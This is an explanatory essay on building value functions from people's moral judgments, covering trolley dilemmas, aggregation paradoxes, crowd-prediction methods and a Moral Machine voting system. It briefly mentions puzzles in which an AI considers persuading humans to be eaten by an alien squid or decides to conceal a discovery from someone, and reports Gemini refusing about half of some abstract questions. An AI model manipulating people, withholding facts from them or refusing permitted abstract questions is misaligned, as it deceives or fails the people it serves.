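The median works like a majority vote. If more than ten legs are at stake, three of the five respondents would save the legs, and it doesn't matter how far the other two are from agreeing. But if more than half of the respondents refuse, the median answer is "no number", as it was for all six pairs of illnesses. None of these methods shows whether one respondent's −100 for a death represents the same amount of concern as another's, which is a problem for any rule that combines people's values.

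### Asking for the same number in different ways

Before averaging equivalence numbers, a researcher should check that they don't depend on how the question is worded. Answers to questions about happiness and suffering suggest that wording may matter a good deal. In those questions, respondents judge whole populations and nobody has to kill or rescue anyone, so these are not lethal dilemmas.

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked what percentages of happy and unhappy people would make a world good overall. The median answers implied that it takes about three or four happy people to outweigh one unhappy person. When a pilot study asked how many times larger the happy group would have to be, the median was 8.5, although both questions measure the same ratio. In another pilot, participants could push a button to create a world containing ten people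 who generally suffer, and the median number of happy people they required was 1,000, or 100 for each sufferer. This question also differed in substance, because the participant would be causing the suffering.

People's answers also depended surprisingly little on how intense the suffering was. To outweigh 38% of people being very mildly unhappy, they wanted the other 62% to be in the greatest bliss imaginable, a ratio of 1.6 to 1. When the unhappy people were instead in the worst suffering imaginable, they wanted 72% in bliss, a ratio of 2.6 to 1. Taken literally, these answers imply that the worst suffering imaginable is only about 1.6 times as bad as very mild unhappiness, which probably nobody believes. The percentage scale may partly explain this, because a ratio of 100 to 1 corresponds to 99%, which doesn't look much more demanding than 90%, a ratio of only 9 to 1.

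Answers to trolley problems can also change with the story. Participants favoured killing four people to save five by shooting down a missile, but were evenly split on killing one to save two in the vaguer terrorist plot, even though the second choice saved more people for each person killed. Nelkin and colleagues suspect that people are more willing to act when a case is described concretely. Someone who estimated *w* from one story would wrongly predict the answers to the other.

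### Torture and dust specks

If most people say that no number of cysts could outweigh a death, a value function might have to reflect that answer, or it might exclude it as a mistake. The best-known argument that it is a mistake comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked in 2007 whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. He thought the specks were worse.

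The argument goes from torture to dust specks in small steps. It seems worse for a thousand people to be tortured for slightly less than fifty years than for one person to be tortured for the full fifty. It seems worse still for a million people to suffer something slightly milder. After enough steps, each person gets only a dust speck in the eye. If there are 100 steps and each multiplies the number of victims by 1,000, the final number is 10³⁰⁰, which is finite but far more people than could ever exist. If each outcome is worse than the one before, and "worse than" carries over from step to step, that many specks are worse than the torture. The same argument works with a death at the start and mild headaches at the end.

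People also seem to accept small risks of death in their own lives to avoid smaller harms. Someone who drives to a pharmacy for migraine tablets accepts a tiny risk of a fatal crash. If the risk is one in ten million and ten million people make the trip, about one of them will die so that the others can get rid of their migraines. Someone who thinks no number of migraines outweighs a death can reply that each driver takes a risk for his own benefit, whereas a doctor who lets a patient die to cure other people's migraines makes one person bear all the harm.

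The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve developed a version of partial aggregation that explains what is special about the patient. As Kneer and Viehoff describe it, everyone who could benefit has a claim to help, and the claim is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they are. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. Claims to avoid paraplegia count against a claim to avoid death, so a thousand of them can outweigh it, but claims to avoid a migraine don't count, however many there are.

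Voorhoeve decides which harms count against a death by asking what a person may refuse to give up to save a stranger. A person may refuse to lose his legs, so lost legs count. He may not let the stranger die to avoid a migraine, so migraines don't count. Kneer and Viehoff tested whether ordinary people's views fit together in this way. Of 138 participants, 66% said that treating severed fingers, however many, could not outweigh saving one life. If they reasoned as Voorhoeve does, they should also say that a person must give up a finger to save a life. But 41% of them thought morality required only smaller sacrifices, compared with 60% of those who thought enough fingers could outweigh a life. The difference is in the direction Voorhoeve's explanation predicts, but there are many exceptions. His theory could still be correct, since it is about what people ought to think.

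Partial aggregation also has odd consequences. In a case by the philosopher Patrick Tomlin, a rescuer can save either one dying person or ten people facing severe impairment, and the ten have a slightly stronger combined claim. Then one person facing mild impairment joins the dying person, and a billion such people join the ten. The billion don't count because their claims compete with a death, but the one does count because his claim competes only with severe impairments. His claim can be enough that the rescuer should switch to the dying person's group, even though the other group has gained a billion people.

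The steps from torture to specks are a more serious problem for anyone who wants a value function. Someone who accepts every step but still thinks the torture is worse has ranked the outcomes in a circle, and no assignment of numbers to outcomes can represent that ranking. A function can avoid the circle if the total harm of many migraines levels off. For example, if a death counts as −100, *m* migraines could count as −50*m*/(*m* + 1,000). Their total would always stay below half the weight of a death, so no number of migraines could outweigh a death. But the millionth migraine, which would hurt just as much as the first, would count for only about a millionth as much.

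## Predictions of what other people would answer

Someone who would not push the large person off the bridge can also estimate how many people out of 100 would approve of pushing him. Researchers can use her estimate to learn how unusual she thinks her own view is.

### Expected approval in England and China

For *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, Xinyu Jiang and Nigel Harvey gave all their participants, 94 English and 94 Chinese, two versions of both Switch and Footbridge. The train would kill anyone it hit in one version and injure them severely, but without life-changing consequences, in the other. For each case, participants first estimated other people's approval and then their own likelihood of acting, both on a scale from 0 to 100.

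In both groups, the average estimate of other people's approval was higher than the average likelihood of acting. Averages for individual questions ranged from 25 to 62 in the English sample and from 20 to 55 in the Chinese sample. Together with the published analysis of variance, these ranges imply a gap between the two measures of roughly 15 points for the English participants and a little over 20 for the Chinese. Both measures were higher for Switch than for Footbridge, whether the dilemma involved death or injury.

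This gap is the reverse of the one Gold and colleagues found, where more people would act than thought acting permissible. The order of the questions probably doesn't explain the difference, because Tassy and colleagues also asked about acceptability first and still found that people were more willing to act than to approve. Jiang and Harvey think the difference arises because earlier researchers asked participants what they themselves found acceptable, whereas the London researchers asked what 100 other people would.

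People who refuse to sacrifice anyone seem more trustworthy, and most of us like to think we are more trustworthy than average. Jiang and Harvey suggest that participants therefore saw themselves as less willing than others to sacrifice someone. They cite as support another part of the experiment by Gold and colleagues, in which participants judged an act more right when somebody else did it than when they did it themselves. Gold and colleagues explained this result differently, suggesting that people think others have more control over a situation than they themselves would have.

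Both explanations may be unnecessary. A woman might find pushing acceptable, know that she could never do it, and assume that everybody else is like her. She would report a low likelihood of acting and high approval among others, though she sees no difference between herself and them. The two questions differ both in whom they are about and in whether they concern approving or acting. To separate these two differences, researchers would have to ask the same people whether they approve, whether they would act, and how many others they think would do each.

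The Chinese participants expected about as much approval as the English ones did (the difference of 0.1 standard deviations was not significant), but they were about 0.28 standard deviations less willing to act. Jiang and Harvey suggest that Chinese people are more sensitive to what others think. This cannot simply mean that they give other people's approval more weight, because that would shrink the gap between the approval they expect and their own willingness to act, and the Chinese gap was larger. Suppose somebody's own view would make her 30% likely to act, and she expects 55% of people to approve. If her answer is a weighted average with a weight of 20% on other people's approval, she will say 35%, which is 20 points below the approval she expects. With a weight of 50%, she will say 42.5%, and the gap shrinks to 12.5 points.

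The suggestion is more plausible if people fear blame for acting more than blame for doing nothing, which Jiang and Harvey also propose. A person who expects half of those around her to disapprove would then hold back, especially in a society where disapproval has serious consequences. In earlier research by Gold and colleagues, Chinese participants who chose not to act in Switch most often said that they had no right to intervene.

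The evidence that the gap differs between the two countries is weak. The difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.042), and the samples were not well matched. The English participants were 40 years old on average and about half were men, while the Chinese participants were 27 on average and about a third were men.

### Twelve puzzles for blog readers

The blogger dynomight asked readers about twelve moral puzzles, and 1,547 people had answered when the results appeared. Readers gave their own view and estimated what percentage of "current Western adults" would agree.

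The puzzles came in three batches, each stranger than the last. One puzzle in the first batch was whether the law should require egg producers to detect male chicks before they hatch, at an extra cost of $0.02 per egg. Producers kill seven billion male chicks each year because the chicks will never lay eggs. In the second batch, an AI considers trying to persuade all humans to let a giant alien squid eat them, because the squid feels everything ten trillion times more deeply than they do. In the third, an AI discovers that Bob from Ohio is the only conscious being and decides not to tell him.

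The puzzle closest to a sacrificial dilemma was in the first batch. Alice's grandmother is terminally ill and will spend her whole fortune on medical care before she dies. Alice would inherit whatever is left and could save a child's life with every $5,000 of it, so she considers killing her grandmother painlessly and in secret. About 190 readers, or 12.21%, thought she should. That share is slightly higher than the 11.32% who did not support the rule about chicks.

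dynomight's readers expected Western adults to differ from them, but this tells us nothing about how good their predictions were. Suppose they predicted that 4% of Western adults would want Alice to kill her grandmother. If a poll of Western adults then found exactly 4%, the prediction would be perfect, even though three times as many readers approved. Readers and Western adults are different populations, and measuring the error would take a poll of Western adults, which dynomight did not have.

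dynomight also put the puzzles to eight AI models in almost the same words, adding only that the question was abstract and that the model should give a number. Google's Gemini refused about half of the questions. Otherwise, the models' predictions were fairly close to the readers' average prediction, though the answers were more scattered for the stranger puzzles. This scatter need not reflect moral disagreement. Everyone could hold the same opinion about Bob and still have no idea what other people think about him, because nobody has ever had reason to discuss it.

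The models and the readers agreed closely, but they could both have made the same mistake about Western adults. Models look less accurate when their predictions are compared with people's actual answers. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a test in which two OpenAI models predicted how 940 people had rated 60 situations. The predictions correlated highly with the ratings but were clearly off in 52 of the 60 cases. This is possible because a correlation doesn't measure whether predictions are too high or too low overall. If people rate three acts 10, 20 and 30 and a model predicts 30, 40 and 50, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is 20 points too high.

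Predictions may also be worse for some populations than for others. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports research in which language models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimated those of people elsewhere. The Ohio State researchers used GPT-4o and an older model, and dynomight's test included GPT-4.1, so newer models may do better or worse.

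### False consensus and pluralistic ignorance

People show false consensus when they project their own view onto others and so overestimate how many share it. They show pluralistic ignorance when they misjudge what most people in their own group think, for example when most privately approve of something but believe that most others do not. Researchers can distinguish the two by asking members of one population for their own answers and for their predictions of what the others would answer. In the following invented cases, 60% of people say "yes" to a question.

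| | Average prediction of those who say "yes" | Average prediction of those who say "no" | Average prediction overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate predictions | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| False consensus | 70% | 45% | 60% |
| Pluralistic ignorance | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Both | 50% | 25% | 40% |

False consensus appears as a difference between the two camps' predictions. It can be strong even when the overall average prediction is exactly right, because the camps' errors may cancel out. Pluralistic ignorance appears as a difference between the overall average prediction and the true share.

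Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers*, found the pattern of false consensus in Switch. They asked 205 Chinese students what they would do, and 66% said they would switch the track. The students then estimated how likely a railway worker in the same position was to do so. Those who would switch gave estimates about 17 points higher than those who would not (95% confidence interval 12 to 22 points). Judging from the published statistics, the gap was about 13 points in a second experiment, which included a photograph of the decision-maker, and only 6 or 7 in a third, where the decision-maker was an AI system with a cartoon-like avatar. Students may have thought their own choice was a poorer guide to what a machine would do.

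Projection of this kind is not always a mistake. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) cites psychological research suggesting that people treat their own answer as an "informative sample of one". Someone who has no other information should do exactly that. If she starts out thinking every possible share of "yes" answers is equally likely, and has observed *k* "yes" answers among *n* people including herself, her best estimate of the share is

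(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

With only her own answer to go on, she should predict that 67% of people will say "yes" if she says "yes" herself, and 33% if she says "no". These estimates are 33 points apart, although neither results from bad reasoning. If she also knows three other people's answers, her own answer shifts the estimate by 17 points, about as much as it did in the first experiment with Chinese students. If she knows twenty others' answers, it shifts the estimate by only 4 points. The students presumably knew more about their fellow citizens than they could have learned from three people's answers, so they probably did project too much. But the gap between the predictions of those who said "yes" and those who said "no" doesn't prove this without some measure of what else they knew.

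The students also relied on information that should hardly have mattered. They thought a worker named Liu Guoguo, which has the repeated syllable of a childish nickname, was 60% likely to switch the track, compared with 69% for a worker named Liu Guo. A baby-faced photograph lowered the estimate by 13 points compared with a mature face. Zhang and Liu expected childlike names and faces to lower the estimates because childlike people seem warmer, but participants who saw the decision-maker as warmer were more likely to expect a switch. People may think that childlike decision-makers are too passive to act.

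It is harder to say whether the English and Chinese participants showed pluralistic ignorance, because Jiang and Harvey did not ask whether they themselves approved of acting. If fewer of them approved than would have acted, as in Gold and colleagues' research, then true approval was lower than the average likelihood of acting, and participants overestimated it by more than the 15 or 20 points between their answers. But if they were like the woman who approved of pushing and could not do it, they may have been right about each other's approval.

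### Expecting others to behave worse

Researchers who study dishonesty can compare predictions with actual behavior. *Beliefs versus Reality* combines 11 experiments in which 8,127 participants could lie anonymously for personal gain and estimated what percentage of others would lie. On average, they overestimated dishonesty by 14 percentage points. In a further experiment, telling participants the true figures improved their opinion of other people.

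These questions were about lying, so the 14-point error can't serve as a correction for Footbridge. But if people regard sacrificing someone as the less scrupulous option, they may overestimate how many others would accept it, just as they overestimate how many would lie.

Predictions can also change with wording that should make no difference. Critcher and Dunning (2013), in *Predicting Persons' Versus a Person's Goodness*, told 91 Yale undergraduates about a survey of academic honesty at American colleges. Some estimated what percentage of students had been honest over the past 30 days, and their average answer was 48%. Others estimated how likely it was that one randomly chosen student, with the initials L.B., had been honest, and their average was 62%. The two numbers ought to be equal, because if 48 students in 100 are honest, a student drawn at random has a 48% chance of being honest.

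After six further experiments, Critcher and Dunning concluded that people who think about one person consider what that person's conscience would tell them to do, while people who think about a population consider social norms and pressures. The difference was larger for good deeds, which people attribute mainly to conscience, than for misdeeds, which they think both conscience and social pressure restrain. This matters when comparing studies of dilemmas, because the Chinese students estimated what one railway worker would do, whereas the English and Chinese participants in London's study estimated the opinions of 100 people. Participants in the two studies might have given different numbers even if they had held the same beliefs about others.

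People also predict how others see them, which psychologists call meta-perception. In Lees, Young and Waytz (2022), *Morally questionable actors' meta-perceptions are accurate but overly positive*, participants described a time when they had done something bad for a good reason. One had stolen food for a cat, and another had called in sick to go on a child's school trip. Participants rated how much motives such as compassion, anger and self-interest had driven them, and predicted how a stranger would rate the same motives. Across the studies, 933 strangers then read and rated the stories.

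The predictions were fairly accurate, with a standardised association of about 0.45 between predicted and actual ratings in the first two studies. But much of this accuracy seems to have come from projection. Participants mostly assumed that strangers would see them as they saw themselves, and the strangers often did. Their predictions closely followed their own account of their motives (0.83 in both studies). Once Lees and colleagues controlled for that account, the strangers' actual ratings had almost no further association with the predictions (0.03 to 0.04). Participants were much worse at predicting how strangers would misread them, and they expected to look better than they did.

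Lees and colleagues cite evidence that people correctly expect observers to see someone who minimises harm in a dilemma as capable, and someone who sticks to a moral rule as likable.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Predicted answers might also help choose between personal answers. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if another answer gets more votes.

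Suppose 60% of a crowd answer "yes" to a question, but the crowd predicts, on average, that 70% will. "No" gets 40% of the votes instead of the predicted 30%, which makes it "surprisingly popular", so the rule selects "no".

*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) explains the idea with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say "yes", presumably because Philadelphia is the state's best-known city. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say "no", but they can guess that most others will say "yes". Both groups therefore predict many "yes" votes, and fewer people vote "yes" than predicted.

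A numerical example shows why the rule works. Suppose everybody knows that 80% of people would say "yes" if "yes" were correct, and that 60% would still say "yes" if "no" were correct, because of a common misconception. Nobody is certain which answer is correct, so each person predicts an average of the two figures, weighted by how likely they think each case is. Every prediction therefore falls between 60% and 80%. If 60% actually vote "yes", that is lower than everybody predicted, so "no" must be correct. If 80% do, that is higher than everybody predicted, so "yes" must be correct. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) states this as a theorem about two possible worlds.

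The invented crowd fits this model almost exactly. If people initially consider the two cases equally likely, those who lean towards "yes" predict that 71% will say "yes", and those who lean towards "no" predict 67%. When 60% say "yes", the average prediction is 69.5%. The small difference between the two groups is the harmless kind of projection described above, in which people use their own answer as evidence.

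The rule has worked well on questions with known answers. In tests on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and art prices, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote that gave confident people more weight, according to MIT News. Weighting by confidence can fail because people who have never heard of Harrisburg can be very confident that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania.

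### Why the rule needs a correct answer

Prelec and colleagues suggest that their method could also apply to unique problems such as legal disputes and judgements of artistic merit. However, their test with art was about prices, which are on record, rather than artistic merit, which nobody can look up.

Applying the rule to Footbridge means assuming that there is a correct answer to whether the bystander should push, that more people would say "yes" if pushing were right than if it were wrong, and that respondents have some idea how many would say so in each case. In the Philadelphia example, the truth affects the vote because some people have learned it at school or seen it on a map. It isn't clear what the equivalent would be in ethics. Even people who believe in objective moral truths disagree about how, or whether, those truths influence what we think.

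The idea of two possible worlds is also harder to apply to moral questions than to factual ones. The method depends on what *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* describes as knowledge of how people would have voted if the truth had been different. Pennsylvania could have had a different capital, but if pushing the large person is wrong, it is hard to imagine a world in which pushing is right and all the ordinary facts are the same. It is even harder to estimate how many people in that world would approve of pushing.

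A defender of the method can reply that the same is true of mathematics. A large prime number could not have failed to be prime, but people can still be unsure whether it is, and a crowd that includes a few mathematicians might well get the right answer by this rule. The reply is partly right, because the "worlds" only need to be possibilities that people cannot rule out. But mathematicians have a procedure that reliably distinguishes primes from other numbers, and people dispute whether anyone has such a procedure for moral questions.

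An answer may be surprisingly popular, meaning more common than people predicted, only because people are wrong about each other. Suppose 40% of people would lie for money and the average prediction is 54%, an overestimate of 14 points, which is the average error in the research on dishonesty. Honesty is then surprisingly popular because people are too cynical about each other, and it would be so whether or not the lies did any harm. Similarly, in the puzzle about Alice, if dynomight's readers had predicted that only 5% of them would approve of killing the grandmother, when 12% did, the rule would have implied that Alice should kill her.

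The rule might still help with the factual questions inside a dilemma. For example, engineers in the crowd may know whether a body could stop a boxcar, while others may get it wrong. The rule could also help in a search for an idealised value function. Researchers could record which answers to a set of dilemmas are surprisingly popular, give people facts, arguments and time to think, and see whether those answers gain support. If they usually did, predictions would be a quick way to forecast how reflection changes people's answers. Researchers could use them this way without assuming that the surprisingly popular answers are morally correct.

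Extending the method from one question to a scale of harms would be laborious. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* points out that the original version requires people to predict the popularity of every possible ranking. Five harms can be ranked in 120 ways, and ten in more than 3.6 million. The method would still give only a ranking, and a value function also needs the distances between harms.

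### Learning how the crowd split

Respondents' predictions of other people's views are often wrong, but telling respondents the real figures may change their own answers. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, measured this effect using 135 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault. Forum users had posted 54,827 verdicts on these conflicts.

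Each of 2,159 participants judged two conflicts and rated their confidence, then judged the conflicts again. In between, some saw what percentage of forum users had agreed and disagreed with them. Others saw how many users on each side had sounded certain, based on a language model's classification of the comments. A third group saw both, and a control group did an unrelated task. The researchers counted a judgement as weakened if the participant changed the verdict or became less confident in it, and as strengthened if they kept the verdict and became more confident.

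| What participants saw | Judgements weakened | Judgements strengthened, where confidence could still rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other people | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How the crowd had split | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

None of these displays contained an argument or a new fact about the conflict. Participants who learned from the split that they were in the minority weakened their judgements 27.3% of the time, compared with 7.9% for those in the majority. When participants saw only how certain people were, they weakened their judgements more often if the other side sounded more certain than their own (18.5% versus 5.3%). When the split was shown too, weakening was still clearly associated with the certainty of people on their own side, but no longer clearly associated with the certainty of people who disagreed with them.

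Treating a crowd's verdict as evidence can be reasonable, especially for somebody who has thought about a case for only two minutes. One participant wrote that an almost even split had left them a little uncertain either way. But the crowd may be wrong, and Chen and colleagues do not claim that the revised judgements were better than the originals. They measured the change only minutes later, so nobody knows how long it lasted.

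The results may not carry over to trolley cases, because the researchers left out potentially distressing topics, including death. More serious conflicts did not produce consistently larger or smaller changes, but none of those included came close to killing somebody. In a 2017 experiment by Bostyn and Roets, which Jiang and Harvey describe, participants conformed strongly to majorities who rejected a sacrifice but less to majorities who favoured one. If this is typical, and most people oppose pushing but favour flipping the switch, showing people the true split would lower support for pushing more than it would raise support for flipping the switch.

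Displays like these can also make a population look more united than it would if its members answered independently. Suppose a vote splits 60 to 40, and after seeing the result 10% of the minority and 3% of the majority change sides. The majority grows to 62.2%. If the researchers show the new figures and the same proportions switch each time, the majority will keep growing for a while, even though nobody has heard an argument for either side. Anyone looking for an idealised value function could easily mistake this growth for convergence through reflection.

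Asking for a prediction might itself have a similar but weaker effect. Jiang and Harvey's participants had to think about the approval of 100 people just before saying what they would do. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment with the questions in the opposite order, or with a separate group for each question. Separate groups would prevent one answer from influencing the other, but the researchers could no longer tell whether people who would act expect more approval than people who wouldn't.

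## Combining the answers into one function

Even if researchers question people separately, so that no one's answer influences another's, they still need a rule for combining the answers into one value function. Majority voting, the obvious choice, can fail even when each person's answers are consistent.

### Majority cycles

Suppose the bystander in Switch has a third option, turning the boxcar onto himself. Three groups of equal size rank the options as follows.

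| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Do nothing | Divert | Sacrifice himself |
| Group 2 | Divert | Sacrifice himself | Do nothing |
| Group 3 | Sacrifice himself | Do nothing | Divert |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer doing nothing to diverting, so doing nothing wins that vote by two to one. Groups 1 and 2 prefer diverting to self-sacrifice, and groups 2 and 3 prefer self-sacrifice to doing nothing, so diverting and self-sacrifice win those votes by the same margin. No value function can represent this majority cycle, because it would have to give doing nothing a higher number than diverting, diverting a higher number than self-sacrifice, and self-sacrifice a higher number than doing nothing.

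The outcome of a real vote would depend on the order in which the chair put the options to the vote. If a committee first votes between diverting and self-sacrifice, and then between the winner and doing nothing, doing nothing wins. Either of the other two options would also win if the chair held it back for the final vote.

Cycles are probably uncommon. If people ranked three options at random, a large population would produce a cycle about 9% of the time, and real rankings are less varied than random ones. A cycle among three options also can't arise if one of them is nobody's last choice. For example, if group 3 preferred diverting to doing nothing, diverting would beat both of the other options.

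### Arrow's theorem

Around 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that turn everyone's rankings of three or more options into a single ranking, and asked whether any rule could meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
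- If everyone prefers one option to another, the combined ranking does too.
- The order of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they put anything else.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail whatever everyone else wants.

No rule can meet all of these conditions. Majority voting can produce cycles. The Borda count avoids cycles by giving an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below it, but its ranking of two options can depend on how voters rank the other options.

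Suppose a bystander could either divert the boxcar or push the large person. Of 100 people, 60 rank doing nothing first, diverting second and pushing last. The other 40 rank diverting first, pushing second and doing nothing last. If an option gets one point each time someone ranks it above another option, doing nothing gets 120 points, diverting 140 and pushing 40, so diverting wins. If the researcher drops pushing from the survey, doing nothing wins by 60 points to 40, although nobody has changed their mind.

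The Borda result might be a reasonable compromise, because diverting is nobody's last choice. But 60% of people prefer doing nothing to diverting, and a researcher can reverse the ranking of those two options by asking about a third.

Anyone who builds a value function from rankings alone has to give up at least one of Arrow's conditions. The easiest to give up may be the requirement that the method handle every combination of rankings, since people's actual rankings may be similar enough for majority voting to work. Another option is to compare how strongly different people hold their preferences. Arrow's theorem does not apply to methods that do this, because it covers only methods that ignore preference strength.

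### Adding up utilities

The simplest such rule adds up everyone's utilities, which are the numbers their value functions give to each option. The best-known argument for doing so is a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that every person, and society as a whole, weights outcomes by their probabilities, as Anna and Ben did with their gambles, and that society agrees with its members whenever they are unanimous. He showed that society's value function must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones.

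The theorem does not determine the weights. Suppose 60 people prefer option A by 1 unit each, and 40 people prefer option B by 5 units each. A wins a vote by 60 to 40, but B wins the sum by 200 to 60. Adding the units this way is only valid if a unit is worth the same for everyone. If one unit for each of the 40 is worth less than 0.3 of a unit for each of the 60, A should win.

People's choices cannot show which numbers are right. Multiplying all of Anna's numbers by 3 did not change any of her choices, and doing the same for the 40 people who prefer B would not change theirs. Researchers can put everyone on a common scale by scoring each person's worst option 0 and best option 100, but then a person who would barely mind the worst option counts as much as one who would be devastated by it. The scores also depend on which options are on the list. If a catastrophe is added, the other options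 all score close to 100 for anyone who thinks the catastrophe is far worse than the rest.

People compare one person's losses with another's every day. Almost everyone would agree that losing a leg is worse for one person than losing a phone is for another, and someone who refuses to compare them will find it hard to explain why an ambulance should go to the first person. Rough comparisons may be enough when the difference is that large, but they help less with a conviction that pushing is wrong, because nobody knows how to measure different people's convictions on the same scale.

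### Sums and products

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people want to maximise a sum. They asked Americans to choose the "best compromise" among three health-service proposals affecting three groups of equal size. The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, cheaper visits or longer lives. The table shows two proposals from one of their examples, with the saving per medical visit for each group.

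| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal proposal | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Equal proposal | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

A utilitarian who treats these savings as utilities would choose the unequal proposal because it has the larger sum. The equal proposal has the larger Nash product, which multiplies the groups' benefits instead of adding them. A group that gets almost nothing greatly lowers the product, even if the other groups do well. Moore and colleagues use the product to represent contractualism, the family of views that a decision is right if everyone affected could agree to it.

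The researchers picked 18 cases in which the two rules give different answers and collected 216 responses in each of four conditions. Participants chose the option with the larger product in 116 to 165 of those responses, and the option with the larger sum in only 24 to 38. Random clicking would have given each about 72. The preference for the product was weakest when participants saw only numbers. In that condition, just 42% chose the best option even when the same option was best under both rules, so many participants may not have understood the figures. The preference was stronger with charts, even when the chart displayed the sum.

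Participants also preferred the product to rules that subtract a penalty for inequality or look only at the worst-off group, which is some evidence against the explanation that they just like equal shares. The wording of the question is a more serious problem, because a "compromise" normally gives every side something, and the word therefore counts against a proposal that gives one group only a dollar. Participants might have answered differently if the researchers had asked which proposal was best.

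The product also works without a common unit. Multiplying one group's benefits by 10 multiplies the product for every proposal by 10, so the order stays the same. The order of the sums can change. If group 1's benefits in the table were ten times larger, the sums would be 212 and 612, and the equal proposal would win. But the product depends on where each group's scale starts. Adding 100 to group 1's benefit under both proposals makes the unequal proposal win by 1,030,301 to 392,751. A researcher who uses the product therefore has to decide what counts as zero benefit for each group, which can be as hard as finding a common unit.

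The choice of rule matters more for some sets of questions than for others. When Moore and colleagues applied both rules to data from the Moral Machine's driverless-car dilemmas, the rules gave different answers in only 0.7% of cases, compared with 15% in a collection of everyday moral conflicts. Neither rule explains why people refuse to push the large person off the bridge. If each of the six people counts as 101 if alive and 1 if dead, pushing gives both the larger sum and the larger product.

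### A voting system for driverless cars

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) tried to build a constructed function from people's answers to the Moral Machine. They used 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million visitors, about 14 per visitor. Every choice was between two outcomes, each described by 23 numbers, including how many people of each type would be affected, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally.

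Their program first estimated a separate value function for every visitor. It assumed that a visitor values an outcome by multiplying each of the 23 numbers by a personal weight and adding up the results, and that random noise then shifts the total each time. The probability of choosing outcome *x* over outcome *z* is then

Φ(value of *x* − value of *z*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 into 84% and a difference of 2 into 98%. Suppose a visitor's weights are 0.5 for each person spared and 0.1 for each dog. Sparing three people is worth 1.5 to her, and sparing one person and two dogs is worth 0.7. The difference is 0.8, so she will spare the three people 79% of the time. The program works backwards from a visitor's choices to the weights that make those choices most probable.

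Next, the researchers averaged the weights of all 1.3 million visitors. A car whose brakes have failed has no time to run a separate model for each visitor, but it can use one set of weights almost instantly. It would use the average weights to calculate the value of each available outcome, then choose the outcome with the highest value.

Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that, for their average model, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. Any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking, ranks the option with the highest average value first or tied for first. The Borda count and majority voting between pairs both meet these conditions. The average model also gives consistent answers when options are removed, unlike the Borda count in the bridge example.

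This does not contradict Arrow's theorem, because averaging the weights replaces the 1.3 million visitors with a single average visitor before the voting rule applies. The rule then combines the rankings this average visitor would give on different occasions, with some random noise each time. Averaging therefore treats disagreement between people as doubt within one person. The real visitors might have produced a majority cycle, but an imaginary population whose members share the same weights and differ only by random noise can't.

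Averaging the weights also amounts to adding up utilities, so it needs a common unit. Because the model uses each visitor's own noise as the unit, people who answer more consistently get larger weights and more influence. Suppose two visitors spare the older of two people 60% of the time, and a third spares the younger 98% of the time. Their weights for youth are about −0.25, −0.25 and 2.05. The average is 0.52, so the system will spare the young, although two of the three visitors lean the other way.

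Giving more weight to consistent people's answers may be reasonable if those people care more, but they may just be applying a simple rule. For example, people who had to choose between two similar kidney patients picked the one who drank less.

The researchers could test only parts of the system. In 3,000 imaginary emergencies, the model made by averaging the individual models chose the same outcome as a Borda count of those models 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. This shows that averaging loses little information from the individual models. The test couldn't check whether those models are accurate, because nobody knows what the visitors would have chosen as a group.

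Fourteen choices are not many for estimating 23 weights. In a simulation with only ten features, the estimated models gave the true winner 84% of the time after 30 choices per voter, and 92% after 100. Noothigattu and colleagues expected much of the noise to cancel out across visitors. Random mistakes would cancel out, but a mistake that most visitors make in the same direction would remain in the average. The researchers are more confident about a later version that distributes donated food in Pittsburgh. Its voters are a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, many of whom made as many as 100 choices. The resulting models predicted people's choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

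*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the method to the case where one outcome counts as better than another if a majority prefers it, and finds that the same outcome wins. It also warns that designers need to stop people from gaining influence by lying about their preferences or voting several times.

### Can a vote justify the decision?

A system that accurately combines people's opinions may still do something wrong. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) argue in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that what people prefer cannot by itself establish what anyone ought to do. Even if few people are honest, for example, it doesn't follow that dishonesty is ethical.

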